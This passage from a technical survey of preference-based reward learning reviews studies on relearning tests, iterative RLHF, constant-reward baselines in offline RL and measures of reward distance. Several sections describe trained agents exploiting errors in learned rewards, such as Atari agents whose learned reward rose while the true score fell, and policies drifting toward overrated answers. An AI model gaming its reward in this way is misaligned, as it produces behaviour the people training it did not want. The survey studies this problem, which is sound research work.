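Their argument also makes sense of how developers usually train chatbots, optimising each reply for its own score and ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is the right way to use an advantage, which already includes a reply's consequences for later turns, but it would be a strange way to use a reward.

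### Changing the people instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the model the program assumes (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). They reused the van game and taught everyone its rewards, so that they could calculate each clip's return and regret.

In one experiment, the screen displayed each clip's return or regret beside it. In another, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it. Some of them then judged clips from an unfamiliar game set in space. A third experiment changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgements by return, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgements by regret.

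The table shows how many answers matched the intended rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Change | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| New wording only | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

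Displaying the quantity had a large effect, but this isn't possible in practice because it requires the true reward. Training worked well for partial return and carried over to the new game. Training for regret raised the match by only six or seven points in the same game and not at all in the new one, where people reported finding it harder to concentrate and to work out the quantity. Regret also had less room for improvement, since the control groups in the last three experiments already followed it about 70% of the time. People trained to use regret also agreed with the rule more, rating it 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for partial return.

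Rewording the question moved answers toward partial return by ten points, a useful gain for so little effort, but did not measurably move them toward regret. One version of the game had tunnels that sent the van to random places, so a good decision could end badly. In that version, asking about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 66% to 61%, though this could be chance. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up. It did little to achieve that, but it made the answers significantly more likely under the regret model.

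Apart from the display experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, although answers from the same person are likely to be similar. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game, including 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. The trained groups also saw a question that named the quantity they had learned, so it is hard to separate the effects of training and wording.

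Most of the changes led to better learned rewards, even where they barely affected people's answers. The exception was training people to judge by partial return in the original game. Their answers fitted the assumed model much better than the control group's, yet the rewards learned from those answers often produced poor driving. The clips came from random moves, and too few pairs compared a van that reached its destination early with one still on the road, so the answers didn't determine the constant in the reward. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, labelled by a program, the learned rewards led to nearly optimal driving more often.

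## Can a learned reward train a new agent from scratch?

An agent in the online loop trains on many successive versions of the reward, but only the last version remains when training ends. The relearning test checks what that version can do by itself:

1. Freeze the reward model, so that no further comparisons change it.
2. Train a new agent, with random starting weights, on the frozen reward.
3. Score the new agent on the ground-truth reward.

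McKinney and colleagues use "sampler" for the agent that trained alongside the reward model, because its behaviour supplies the clips. They call the new agent the "relearner".

The final reward can be bad even if the sampler performs well, because at each stage the reward only has to guide the sampler's next improvement. Suppose an early version of the reward teaches a robot to stand up and a later one teaches it to run. If the final version gives the wrong value to lying on the floor, the sampler's performance doesn't suffer, since it no longer lies down. But the relearner starts on the floor, so the same error can stop it from learning to stand. The relearner also explores in a different order, so it may find a loophole that the sampler never reached, and by then nobody is providing the comparisons that would correct the reward.

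### Early signs in Atari games

The agents that rallied endlessly in Pong were an early warning. Christiano and colleagues had trained their reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. This was not quite a relearning test, because the reward model was trained on clumsy play and then used to score skilled play. In a relearning test, a finished reward model, whose training data includes skilled play, is used to train a beginner.

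Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games, using recordings of expert play and up to 6,800 comparisons, most answered by a program. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained online in any game, even though a finished reward should make the game easier to learn. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward rose during training while the true score fell, so the agent was learning to exploit the reward.

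Ibarz and colleagues attribute these loopholes to the learned reward's imprecise timing, which arose because each label covered a whole clip of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The learned reward generally matched the true one well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. If the model gives a reward slightly before the agent picks up an object, for example, the agent might collect that reward repeatedly without ever picking the object up.

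With online training, the labeller can mark such behaviour as bad once it becomes common. The researchers saw temporary drops in the true score during online training, especially with noisy labels, but lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward. They concluded that continuing feedback effectively prevents exploitation in these games. That is a fair conclusion, but it also means that in three of the nine games the finished reward could not prevent exploitation without continuing corrections.

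### A better sampler can leave a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make relearning fail. Their main task was HalfCheetah, a running simulation. They used a single reward network and a method close to PEBBLE, but without its initial exploration. Every run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. They varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each finished reward.

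More training made the sampler better and the relearner worse. Someone who judged the rewards by the sampler's performance would therefore have picked the wrong ones. The fifty relearners per setting test only ten rewards, so they are weaker evidence than if each had tested a different reward.

The proposed cause is that the dataset contains mostly good behaviour. In an example run with 8 million steps, most clips showed fast running, while in one with 1 million steps the clips ranged from poor to good. Suppose the robot needs 500,000 steps of practice to run well. With a budget of 1 million steps, the sampler practises for 20,000 steps per round, so it takes 25 rounds to learn to run, which produce about 1,000 comparisons. With 8 million steps, it practises for 160,000 steps per round and runs well after about three rounds, which produce only about 125 comparisons. The other 1,875 mostly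 compare good runs with each other. They teach the reward model fine distinctions between fast gaits but very little about how to get from stumbling to running, which is what a new agent needs first.

This explanation is plausible but untested. McKinney and colleagues did not, for example, keep the long training budget and add back clips of poor behaviour. The relearner's true score may also be low because it maximised a wrong reward, as in the Atari games, or because it failed to maximise a reward that gave a beginner too little guidance. The crowding explanation fits the second cause better. Comparing how much learned reward the sampler and the relearner earn would distinguish the two causes, as it did in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks.

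The effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 gridworld where the agent had to reach a corner. With more sampler training, both agents improved and then levelled off, and the relearners did slightly better than the samplers. The learned reward did get further from the true one after 400,000 steps, by a measure that ignores shaping and scale. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in so small a world, the sampler either finds the best policy or fails completely, so a gradual decline is unlikely. Another likely reason is that they calculated the gridworld relearners' best policy for the frozen reward directly (with a little randomness) instead of training them by trial and error. This calculation doesn't need the reward to guide it step by step.

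### High rewards in an unvisited room

In a second gridworld, the learned reward is wrong in a way that no amount of searching could fix. A wall with a two-cell gap divides the 20 × 20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The samplers learned to stay inside, so few clips showed the outside room.

McKinney and colleagues ran this experiment with 20 seeds. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. In the failed cases, the network had given some outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell, and the relearner went to those cells. The researchers calculated the relearner's policy directly, so a failed search can't explain these results.

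When they averaged five networks instead, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same as before, so evaluating only the samplers would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

Averaging works here because the networks make different errors in cells missing from their training data. Suppose the inside cells have a learned reward of 2, and each of 200 outside cells gets a random value with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 200 values will typically be about 2.7, which is more than 2, so the agent goes outside. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the highest value to about 1.2, so the agent stays inside.

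The gridworld is a favourable case for ensembles. Each network received only the cell's identity, with nothing to indicate that two cells were alike, so its values for unseen cells were close to arbitrary. In ensembles of language reward models, by contrast, the members shared some of their errors. The HalfCheetah rewards came from single networks, so it is unknown whether an ensemble would have helped there.

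McKinney and colleagues point out that their environments and true rewards are simple. In HalfCheetah, the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the reward model's inputs. They don't know whether the Atari failures have the same cause, or whether shorter sampler training and ensembles would help in larger systems.

Some learned rewards can train a new agent from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their repaired rewards could do so reliably from new random seeds. It may help that part of the reward is handwritten, and that every comparison is between the current policy and a reference policy, so the data don't fill up with near-identical good behaviour.

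### Does it matter if the first agent is good enough?

Someone who wants one working agent for one fixed environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but they would not call such a method reward learning. They argue that it learns a policy from preferences and uses the reward only as a training aid.

The distinction matters when a developer wants to reuse the reward, for example with a better learning algorithm, a larger network or a different robot. It also matters when labelling stops before training does, because the sampler is then training on a frozen reward too. Its behaviour can still get worse after being good so far, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' insulin task showed.

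Successfully training a new agent with a learned reward is only limited evidence that the reward is correct. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined reward networks trained to match the true reward on an expert's behaviour in gridworlds and Atari games. Such a reward may happen to work in one environment for the wrong reason. In one modified gridworld, following the learned reward would have earned none of the true reward. Training a new agent in the original environment would not reveal this failure.

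### When the policy supplies the next reward's data

Developers of language models often repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy. Each policy then determines what the next reward model is trained on, as the HalfCheetah sampler did.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this cycle as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the new data. Ordinary training treats the current reward as fixed. A policy that took the response into account would instead maximise

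r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the current reward for answer y to prompt x. I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's weights if that answer counted slightly more in its training data, and g is the direction of change that most increases the average reward of the policy's answers. They call the second term parameter steering. When training leaves it out, they argue, the policy can exploit errors in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting answers can sustain the problem. They call this alignment collapse.

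In their step-by-step account, the policy shifts toward answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has shifted to other answers that the reward model has not learned to score accurately.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, puts a simplified steering term back into training. When the reward model learns from numerical scores, the policy maximises

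r(x, y) − γ · ( r(x, y) − U(x, y) ) · s(x, y)

where U is the true value of the answer, s measures how strongly training on an answer changes its own score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose answer A has a learned reward of 5 and a true value of 2, while answer B has 4 for both. If γ · s is 0.5, A's score falls to 3.5 and B's stays at 4, so the policy learns to prefer B.

The full term favours any answer that would lead the retrained reward model to give the policy higher scores. This could include a bad answer, if correcting its score raises the scores of others. The simplified term depends only on the answer's own score, which accurate labels move toward its true value.

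The true value is unknown in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the method treats that answer as overrated.

In a small simulation with a known best action, ordinary training approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The simulation used a small reward network and only the latest 50 samples. A larger network largely removed this drift without any correction, and keeping all past data let ordinary training come close to the best action. Gauthier and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the reward model has a single best fit, but this was false at all 81 points they checked in the simulation.

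They then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds and had another language model compare its answers to 817 factual questions with those of an ordinarily trained model. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences won 63% of the comparisons, and the version that estimated the error, which tied on 374 questions, won 55%.

The 63% is not a fair measure of the method, because the correction used the labeller's preferences on every candidate answer, while ordinary training used them only on the answers it selected. The labeller was also a frozen copy of the starting model, and it preferred answers to which that model gave high probability. Some of the gain may therefore come from staying close to the starting model, as a KL penalty would encourage. The 55% is a fairer comparison, but it comes from a single training run and is barely statistically significant.

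In the language-model experiments by Wolf and colleagues, keeping all past comparisons also worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. At the smaller model size, averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models worked less well than keeping all the comparisons. Keeping old data is not always enough. The HalfCheetah reward models also trained on all their past comparisons, but clips of poor behaviour made up too small a share of the data.

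Each policy that Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original model had to improve using only the current reward, which made it close to a relearner. If the reward misled the policy, the next round of comparisons could still correct the mistake, whereas a test after the final round can only detect it.

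## Does the learned reward do better than a constant one?

Offline reinforcement learning resembles the relearning test because a new agent trains on a finished reward. But a good result is weaker evidence for the reward here, because the agent learns from recordings that may already contain good behaviour it can copy. To find out how much the reward contributes, researchers can replace it with a trivial one, such as zero at every step, and train again. If the agent trained on the trivial reward does just as well, the first agent's success is no evidence that the learned reward captured the task.

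### Replacing every reward

Shin and colleagues ran this test on 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline learning. They trained policies on the true rewards and on a constant reward of either zero or the dataset's average. For comparison, they listed the score of a random policy. Their main results use advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an algorithm that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those followed by high returns.

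They summarised each dataset with a degradation score:

degradation = max(T − best, 0) / (T − worst)

Here T is the score after training on the true reward, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of the other three scores. In Maze2D-Umaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a small maze, this gives (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87%. The table shows seven of the datasets. The last part of a HalfCheetah or Hopper name describes the policy that produced the recordings.

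| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87% |
| Maze2D-Medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |
| Flow-Merge-Random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 58% |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah-Medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-Expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 | 0% |
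| Hopper-Medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |

The reward matters in the mazes because the recordings show the ball travelling to many random points, so copying them does not take the ball to the target. In HalfCheetah-Expert, by contrast, the constant reward did better than the true one. Degradation was 17% or less in 12 of the 17 datasets, so good performance on most of this collection is weak evidence that a method has learned a good reward.

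### Why a constant can be enough

AWR gives each recorded action in state s the weight

exp( (G − V(s)) / β )

where G is the return that followed the action in the recording, V(s) is the estimated average return from that state, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. If every reward is zero, G and V(s) are both zero and every weight is 1. The algorithm then simply copies the recordings, which works well if an expert made them.

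A constant other than zero has the same effect when all recordings from a state last equally long. When their lengths differ, it favours some over others. Suppose every step earns 1, and from the same state the robot falls after 30 steps in one recording and after 10 in another. The average return is 20, so at β = 10 the weights are e¹ and e⁻¹, and the policy copies the longer recording about seven times as strongly. It therefore learns to stay upright even though the reward includes no penalty for falling.

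The D4RL results fit this explanation. Hopper is a one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, and the average reward did better than zero in all five Hopper datasets. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, and neither constant was consistently better there. So zero and the average reward are not interchangeable baselines in tasks that can end early. The same leak led Christiano and colleagues to remove variable-length episodes.

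### When a wrong reward beats the recordings

Some policies trained on a wrong reward do much better than the recordings, which copying cannot explain. Li, Misra and colleagues studied these cases in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using five offline algorithms and three wrong rewards: zero, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

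The recordings in Hopper-Medium last 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. A policy that copied them lasted 541 steps. A policy trained with ATAC, an offline algorithm, lasted 808 steps with the true reward, almost exactly 1,000 with zero reward, and 998 with the reversed reward. In this dataset the score is nearly proportional to episode length, although a robot could in principle stay upright without going anywhere.

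Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the algorithm and the data. Offline algorithms cannot try actions out, so they are usually pessimistic and assign low values to actions that may lead to situations missing from the recordings. As a result, the algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward without leaving the recorded states and actions. Li and colleagues call this tendency the "survival instinct".

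If the recordings stop shortly before the robot falls, the fall lies outside the data, so the pessimistic algorithm learns to avoid it. A policy that only imitates one action at a time may copy the start of a recording that ended badly and follow it to the same ending. The pessimistic algorithm instead works backwards from the point where the data ends and avoids the path that leads there.

Whether a policy can do well just by staying within the data depends on the data. With expert recordings, a policy can stay within the data only by behaving like the expert. In Hopper, longer recordings also have higher returns, so a policy that lasts is usually a good one. Li and colleagues call such data positively biased. HalfCheetah lacks this advantage because all its recordings last 1,000 steps. Outside its expert dataset, the wrong rewards in most cases did at best about as well as copying. The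 true reward also generally did better than the wrong ones on recordings from many different policies, since these offer both good and bad ways to stay within the data. More varied data can therefore make a policy more sensitive to errors in the reward.

The effect can also work against the user. If the recordings are biased toward behaviour the user does not want, relabelling them with a better reward may change little.

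Two choices in these experiments helped the wrong rewards. For Hopper and a two-legged walker, the researchers removed the final step of each fall from the data, because otherwise a policy could fall and still stay within the recorded data. On Hopper-Medium, ATAC trained on the true reward lasted about as long with those steps removed as with them included, so the removal mattered less there than the reward. The researchers also tuned the pessimism of most of the algorithms separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, by comparing true scores in trial runs. A developer without the true reward could not do this, so the results show what is possible with a wrong reward more than what to expect from one.

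### Problems with the degradation score

Shin and colleagues used their score to choose five datasets for comparing ways of learning a reward: the two mazes, Flow-Merge (a traffic simulation), HalfCheetah-Random and Kitchen-Complete (in which a robot arm operates objects in a kitchen). They required a degradation above 20% to leave room for a learned reward to improve on a trivial one. HalfCheetah-Random comes to 19.98% from the printed scores, so it is included only by rounding. An earlier workshop version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), used a threshold of 25%, which would have excluded HalfCheetah-Random.

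All the scores are averages over three seeds, with no measure of their spread. The kitchen results are also hard to check because they have only one decimal place. Kitchen-Mixed has a listed degradation of 17%, but the formula should give zero, since the average reward scored 0.5 there and the true reward 0.3.

A low degradation can also mean that neither reward worked. With AWR, all three rewards produced scores of around 500 in HalfCheetah-Expert. BEAR, another offline algorithm, scored 11,329 on the same recordings with the true reward and 11,269 with the average reward. BEAR's result is much better evidence that expert recordings make the reward unnecessary, because its policies ran well.

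For BEAR and two other algorithms, an appendix divides by the absolute value of T instead of by T − worst. This exaggerates differences when T is close to zero. On HalfCheetah-Random, the BCQ algorithm scored −0.6 with the true reward and −1.5 with the average one, a negligible difference in a task where good policies score over 10,000. The appendix reports a degradation of 134%, while the main formula gives about 0.3%.

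Degradation depends on the algorithm. By the main formula, degradation on HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay is 5% for AWR and 73% for CQL, a more pessimistic algorithm that scored 5,603 with the true reward and 1,145 with the best constant. On HalfCheetah-Random, CQL's degradation is 96%. Whether a dataset needs a good reward therefore depends partly on the algorithm, so a trivial-reward baseline has to use the same algorithm as the method it is meant to test.

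### Which comparisons to ask for

Shin and colleagues used their five chosen datasets to test whether selecting questions carefully improves the learned reward. A program answered the questions using the true returns. In the mazes, they began with five random pairs of clips and added one pair per round. For HalfCheetah, they began with 50 and added ten per round.

To estimate what the reward model did not yet know, they used either an ensemble of seven networks or dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and repeats the prediction, here 30 times. They then picked questions in one of two ways. Disagreement is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of predictions that favour clip A. Information gain is

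H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50%. Suppose half the networks give A a 51% chance of being preferred and half give it 49%. Disagreement is at its maximum, 0.25, but the information gain is only 0.0002, because each network is almost undecided. If the predictions are 95% and 5% instead, disagreement is still 0.25, while the information gain rises to 0.49. An answer to the second question would tell the program which networks are wrong.

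In the table, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. The first column shows Shin and colleagues' constant-reward results on the same scale, using the better of the two constants. The kitchen figure comes from the reported degradation.

| Dataset | Best constant reward | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
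|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 13 | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Maze2D-Medium | −11 | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 80 | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Flow-Merge-Random | −73 | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen-Complete | 75 | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

In the mazes and in Flow-Merge, every learned reward did far better than a constant reward. The evidence is weaker in the other two datasets. In HalfCheetah-Random, the true reward scored only 20 points higher than the constant, and one learned reward scored only four points higher. In the kitchen, both dropout methods did worse than the constant.

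The kitchen results also show the mismatch between accuracy and behaviour that Tien and colleagues found. After ten rounds, dropout with disagreement predicted 99.0% of held-out comparisons correctly, the highest accuracy of the five methods, but its policy scored lowest.

Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement is the best way to choose questions and that it beat random questions on all five tasks. The second claim is inconsistent with their own results for Flow-Merge, where ensemble disagreement scored 89 and random questions scored 110. The first claim depends on the offline algorithm. When they replaced AWR with CQL, ensemble disagreement scored lower than random questions in both mazes (55 against 87 in the smaller one and 33 against 41 in the larger).

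With three seeds, one bad run can account for much of the difference between two methods' average scores. In Maze2D-Medium, choosing questions by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random by 15 points on the ordinary average, but by less than one point on an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs. The evidence for learning a reward in these mazes is much stronger than the evidence for any rule for choosing the questions.

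Rewards learned from human answers also did better than a constant one. Six people each labelled 100 pairs for Maze2D-Medium, and the researchers trained rewards on 15 of each person's labels. With randomly chosen labels, the policies scored 120 on average, compared with 135 for the true reward and 35 for the better constant reward. Choosing the labels by ensemble disagreement gave 117.

Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that were not done well in the recordings. In one, they recorded 1,000 episodes of 200 steps each, in which a cart with a pole attached moved at random. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 steps per episode. After preference learning, it was balanced for 111 steps. Another set of preferences produced a policy that spun the pole counter-clockwise for 190 steps. Shin and colleagues report no constant-reward result for these behaviours. But because all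 the episodes are equally long, a constant reward should roughly reproduce the recordings with an algorithm such as AWR, and the learned rewards clearly did better than that.

### Ranked lists and new datasets

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided D4RL because agents trained on wrong rewards do so well on it. They built new datasets, mainly from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained agents on the true reward, stopped when about half the attempts succeeded, and kept everything the agents had done up to then. The datasets therefore mix failures, partial successes and successes.

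They checked these datasets with zero, random and reversed rewards. On the eight main tasks, policies trained on the true reward succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 10% for those trained on zero reward. A learned reward can therefore make much more difference here than in most of D4RL. However, Li and colleagues got good policies from wrong rewards in some Meta-World tasks, after changing them so that success ended the episode.

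The LiRE method sorts clips into ranked lists. It places each new clip by comparing it with the clip in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on, much as Chen and colleagues sorted episodes in their gridworlds. Clips that the labeller considers equal share a rank. With 100 questions per list, each question produced about 11 training pairs, although the lists contained fewer distinct clips than the same number of separate comparisons would.

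LiRE also replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(A preferred to B) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B))

and keeps the reward of every step between 0 and 2. If two clips have returns of 30 and 10, the model predicts a 75% preference for the first. Doubling both returns changes nothing, but adding 10 to each lowers the prediction to 67%. The formula therefore fixes the constant that Bradley-Terry leaves open and leaves the scale open instead. It also stretches the differences between good clips. Bradley-Terry returns of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to returns of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20 under this formula.

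The next table gives the average success rate over the eight tasks with 500 comparisons from a program. Every row uses the same offline algorithm.

| Source of the reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| True reward | 86% |
| LiRE | 75% |
| SeqRank, which compares each new clip with an earlier one | 50% |
| Shin and colleagues' ensemble disagreement | 43% |
| Preference Transformer, which scores a step in light of earlier ones | 41% |
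| Plain reward model | 40% |
| Zero reward | 10% |

Choi and colleagues write that existing methods were rarely better than the plain reward model. This is fair for the Preference Transformer and ensemble disagreement, whose average gains are tiny, and for two methods without a reward model, which did much worse. But SeqRank had a higher average than the plain model on all eight tasks.

Choi and colleagues list results for the trivial rewards separately from their comparison of methods. Together, the results show that the plain reward model did no better than zero reward on three of the eight tasks. On one of these, pressing a button from above, the success rate was 10% with the reward model and 12% with zero reward. Doubling the number of preference comparisons to 1,000 barely helped on any of the three.

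Longer training helped. The plain model and LiRE had both been trained for 300 passes through the comparisons, and Choi and colleagues repeated some of the tests with 5,000. The table again shows averages over the eight tasks.

| Training pairs and formula | 300 passes | 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, Bradley-Terry | 40% | 57% |
| Separate pairs, new formula | 54% | not reported |
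| Ranked lists, Bradley-Terry | 46% | 75% |
| Ranked lists, new formula | 75% | 81% |

With 5,000 passes, the plain model did better than zero reward on every task, so its earlier failures came partly from too little training. The new formula's advantage with ranked lists also shrank from 29 points to 6. The ranked lists still helped a great deal.

In a small test with human labels, one of the researchers answered 200 questions for each method on a new set of button-pressing recordings. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the plain reward model succeeded 38% of the time and the ranked-list method 78%. With the new formula, these rates rose to 43% and 91%. The test had no trivial-reward baseline, and one person's answers are weak evidence of how other labellers would do.

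### Rewards from similarity

Some newer methods move further from the usual reward model. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) divide all the clips into a preferred set and a rejected set, ignoring how the clips were paired for comparison. They train a network to represent the two sets differently, then reward an agent at each step according to how closely its behaviour so far resembles the preferred set.

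Although a wrong label puts two clips in the wrong sets, it has a limited effect on each set's overall representation. But the method discards information about order. For example, a mediocre clip that beats a bad one and loses to a good one ends up in both sets.

Rajaram and colleagues found that their policies performed about equally well with 0 to 20% of labels wrong, while competing methods lost up to 73% of their return on some datasets. With 40% wrong, all the methods did worse. Their main results compare the method with other preference-learning methods, not with a constant reward. A policy trained on a constant reward is also unaffected by wrong labels, so stable performance could mean either that the method tolerates errors or that the reward has little influence on the policy. Two other results favour the first explanation. The competing methods' losses show that the reward matters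 on at least some of the datasets, and the rewards their method learned correlated better with the true ones at every error rate.

### Learning about the environment first

Yang and colleagues also avoided D4RL for their main tests, using 16 simulated tasks with recordings from agents that had explored for novelty, without any task reward. Before using any preferences, their method learns from these recordings which states each of many possible policies would visit. It also learns a list of features b(s) for every state s. A task is then a list of weights z, one for each feature, and the method already has an approximately optimal policy for any weights.

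The preferences only have to determine z. In the simplest version, the loss for a preferred clip A and a rejected clip B is

−log σ( z · b(A) − z · b(B) )

where b(A) is the average of the features over the clip. Yang and colleagues describe this as learning without a reward model. Mathematically, though, it is the Bradley-Terry loss with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, z · b(s). There are far fewer numbers to learn than in a neural network, and, as with Banerjee and colleagues' ten heads, the loss has no separate local minima. The full method then adjusts the features and the policy as well, which removes that guarantee.

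With 2,000 comparisons, the full method had the highest average score in all four groups of tasks. Each score below is the average over four tasks, and the maximum for each task is about 1,000.

| Method | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped | Point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 276 | 254 | 631 | 338 |
| LiRE | 313 | 233 | 379 | 102 |
| Yang and colleagues, full method | 622 | 763 | 847 | 571 |

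LiRE's large lead on its own datasets did not carry over. It did better than ensemble disagreement only in the Cheetah group.

Most of the improvement seems to come from learning about the environment first. Yang and colleagues combined the same early training with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, and this combination scored 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. These scores are lower than the full method's but well above those of the earlier methods.

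They also plotted rewards learned with the Bradley-Terry model against the true rewards in two Walker tasks. The learned values were bunched toward the middle of the range, so good and bad states received similar rewards. This is close to the degenerate case in which the learned reward is nearly constant.

The main results include no baseline with a zero or constant reward, and the Walker scores show why one is needed. The five earlier methods that Yang and colleagues tested, two of them without a reward model, averaged between 233 and 254. Such different methods would be unlikely to score so similarly if each had learned something useful about the task. They may all have done little better than a constant reward would, but we can't tell without that baseline.

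For the new method, the closest substitute for a comparison with a constant reward is a test on two walking tasks in which Yang and colleagues set the weight of the preference loss to zero. The method did worse without the preferences than at any other weight they tried.

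## Can a reward be checked without training a policy on it?

The relearning test and the trivial-reward test both require new policies, which are slow to train and can be dangerous to try on a real robot or patient. A wrong reward can also pass such a test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers place A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that still ranks A first but ranks C above B. The agent goes to A under either reward, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

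The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists two alternatives to training a policy: measuring the distance between the learned reward and a true one, and converting the reward into a form that people can read. A simpler check is to measure the reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which takes almost no compute.

### What held-out accuracy can guarantee

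A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still produce policies that fail, as Tien and colleagues' robot tasks showed. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the general reason, which is that optimising a reward necessarily moves behaviour away from the test data.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right except in one room, where it gives 10 too much at every step. Only one recorded step in 1,000 takes place there, so the average error is 0.01 per recorded step. If the test compares random four-step clips, at most 8 pairs in 1,000 include the room, so the error can lower accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. But a policy that walks into the room and stays there collects the extra 10 at every step.

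A guarantee is possible if the policy cannot move too far from the data. Let ε be the average size of the reward error per step on the test data. Take the policy that is best under the true reward and the one that is best under the learned reward, and suppose that neither ever makes a transition more than K times as often as the data do. The average error along either policy's path is then at most Kε per step, so the loss in true return is at most

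2 · K · ε / (1 − γ)

The bound has a factor of 2 because the learned reward may undervalue the best policy and also overvalue the other one. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 if K is 1, but the limit rises to 2,000 if K is 1,000, as it is for the policy that stays in the room. For a fixed dataset that covers everything the two policies might do, a small enough error therefore guarantees a good policy. But for any given error above zero, the policy can still be bad if the dataset has too little data on something the two policies might do.

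Preference accuracy gives less assurance than this, because it counts correct rankings and does not measure ε at all.

### Measuring the distance to the true reward

In a simulated task, the experimenter knows the true reward and can compare the learned one with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is a poor way to do this, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward by ten changes its values a lot without changing the behaviour it leads to, and a tiny reward leads to the opposite behaviour from its negative even though their values are almost equal.

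Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes any potential shaping. It converts each reward R to a canonical form,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′) ]

where the experimenter chooses the distributions from which the random states S and S′ and the random action A come. The three averages are the typical reward for leaving s′, for leaving s, and for any transition at all. If someone shapes R with a potential Φ whose average is m, the four terms change by

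- γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ² · m − γ · Φ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γ · m
- γ · m − γ² · m

These add up to zero, so a reward and its shaped version have the same canonical form.

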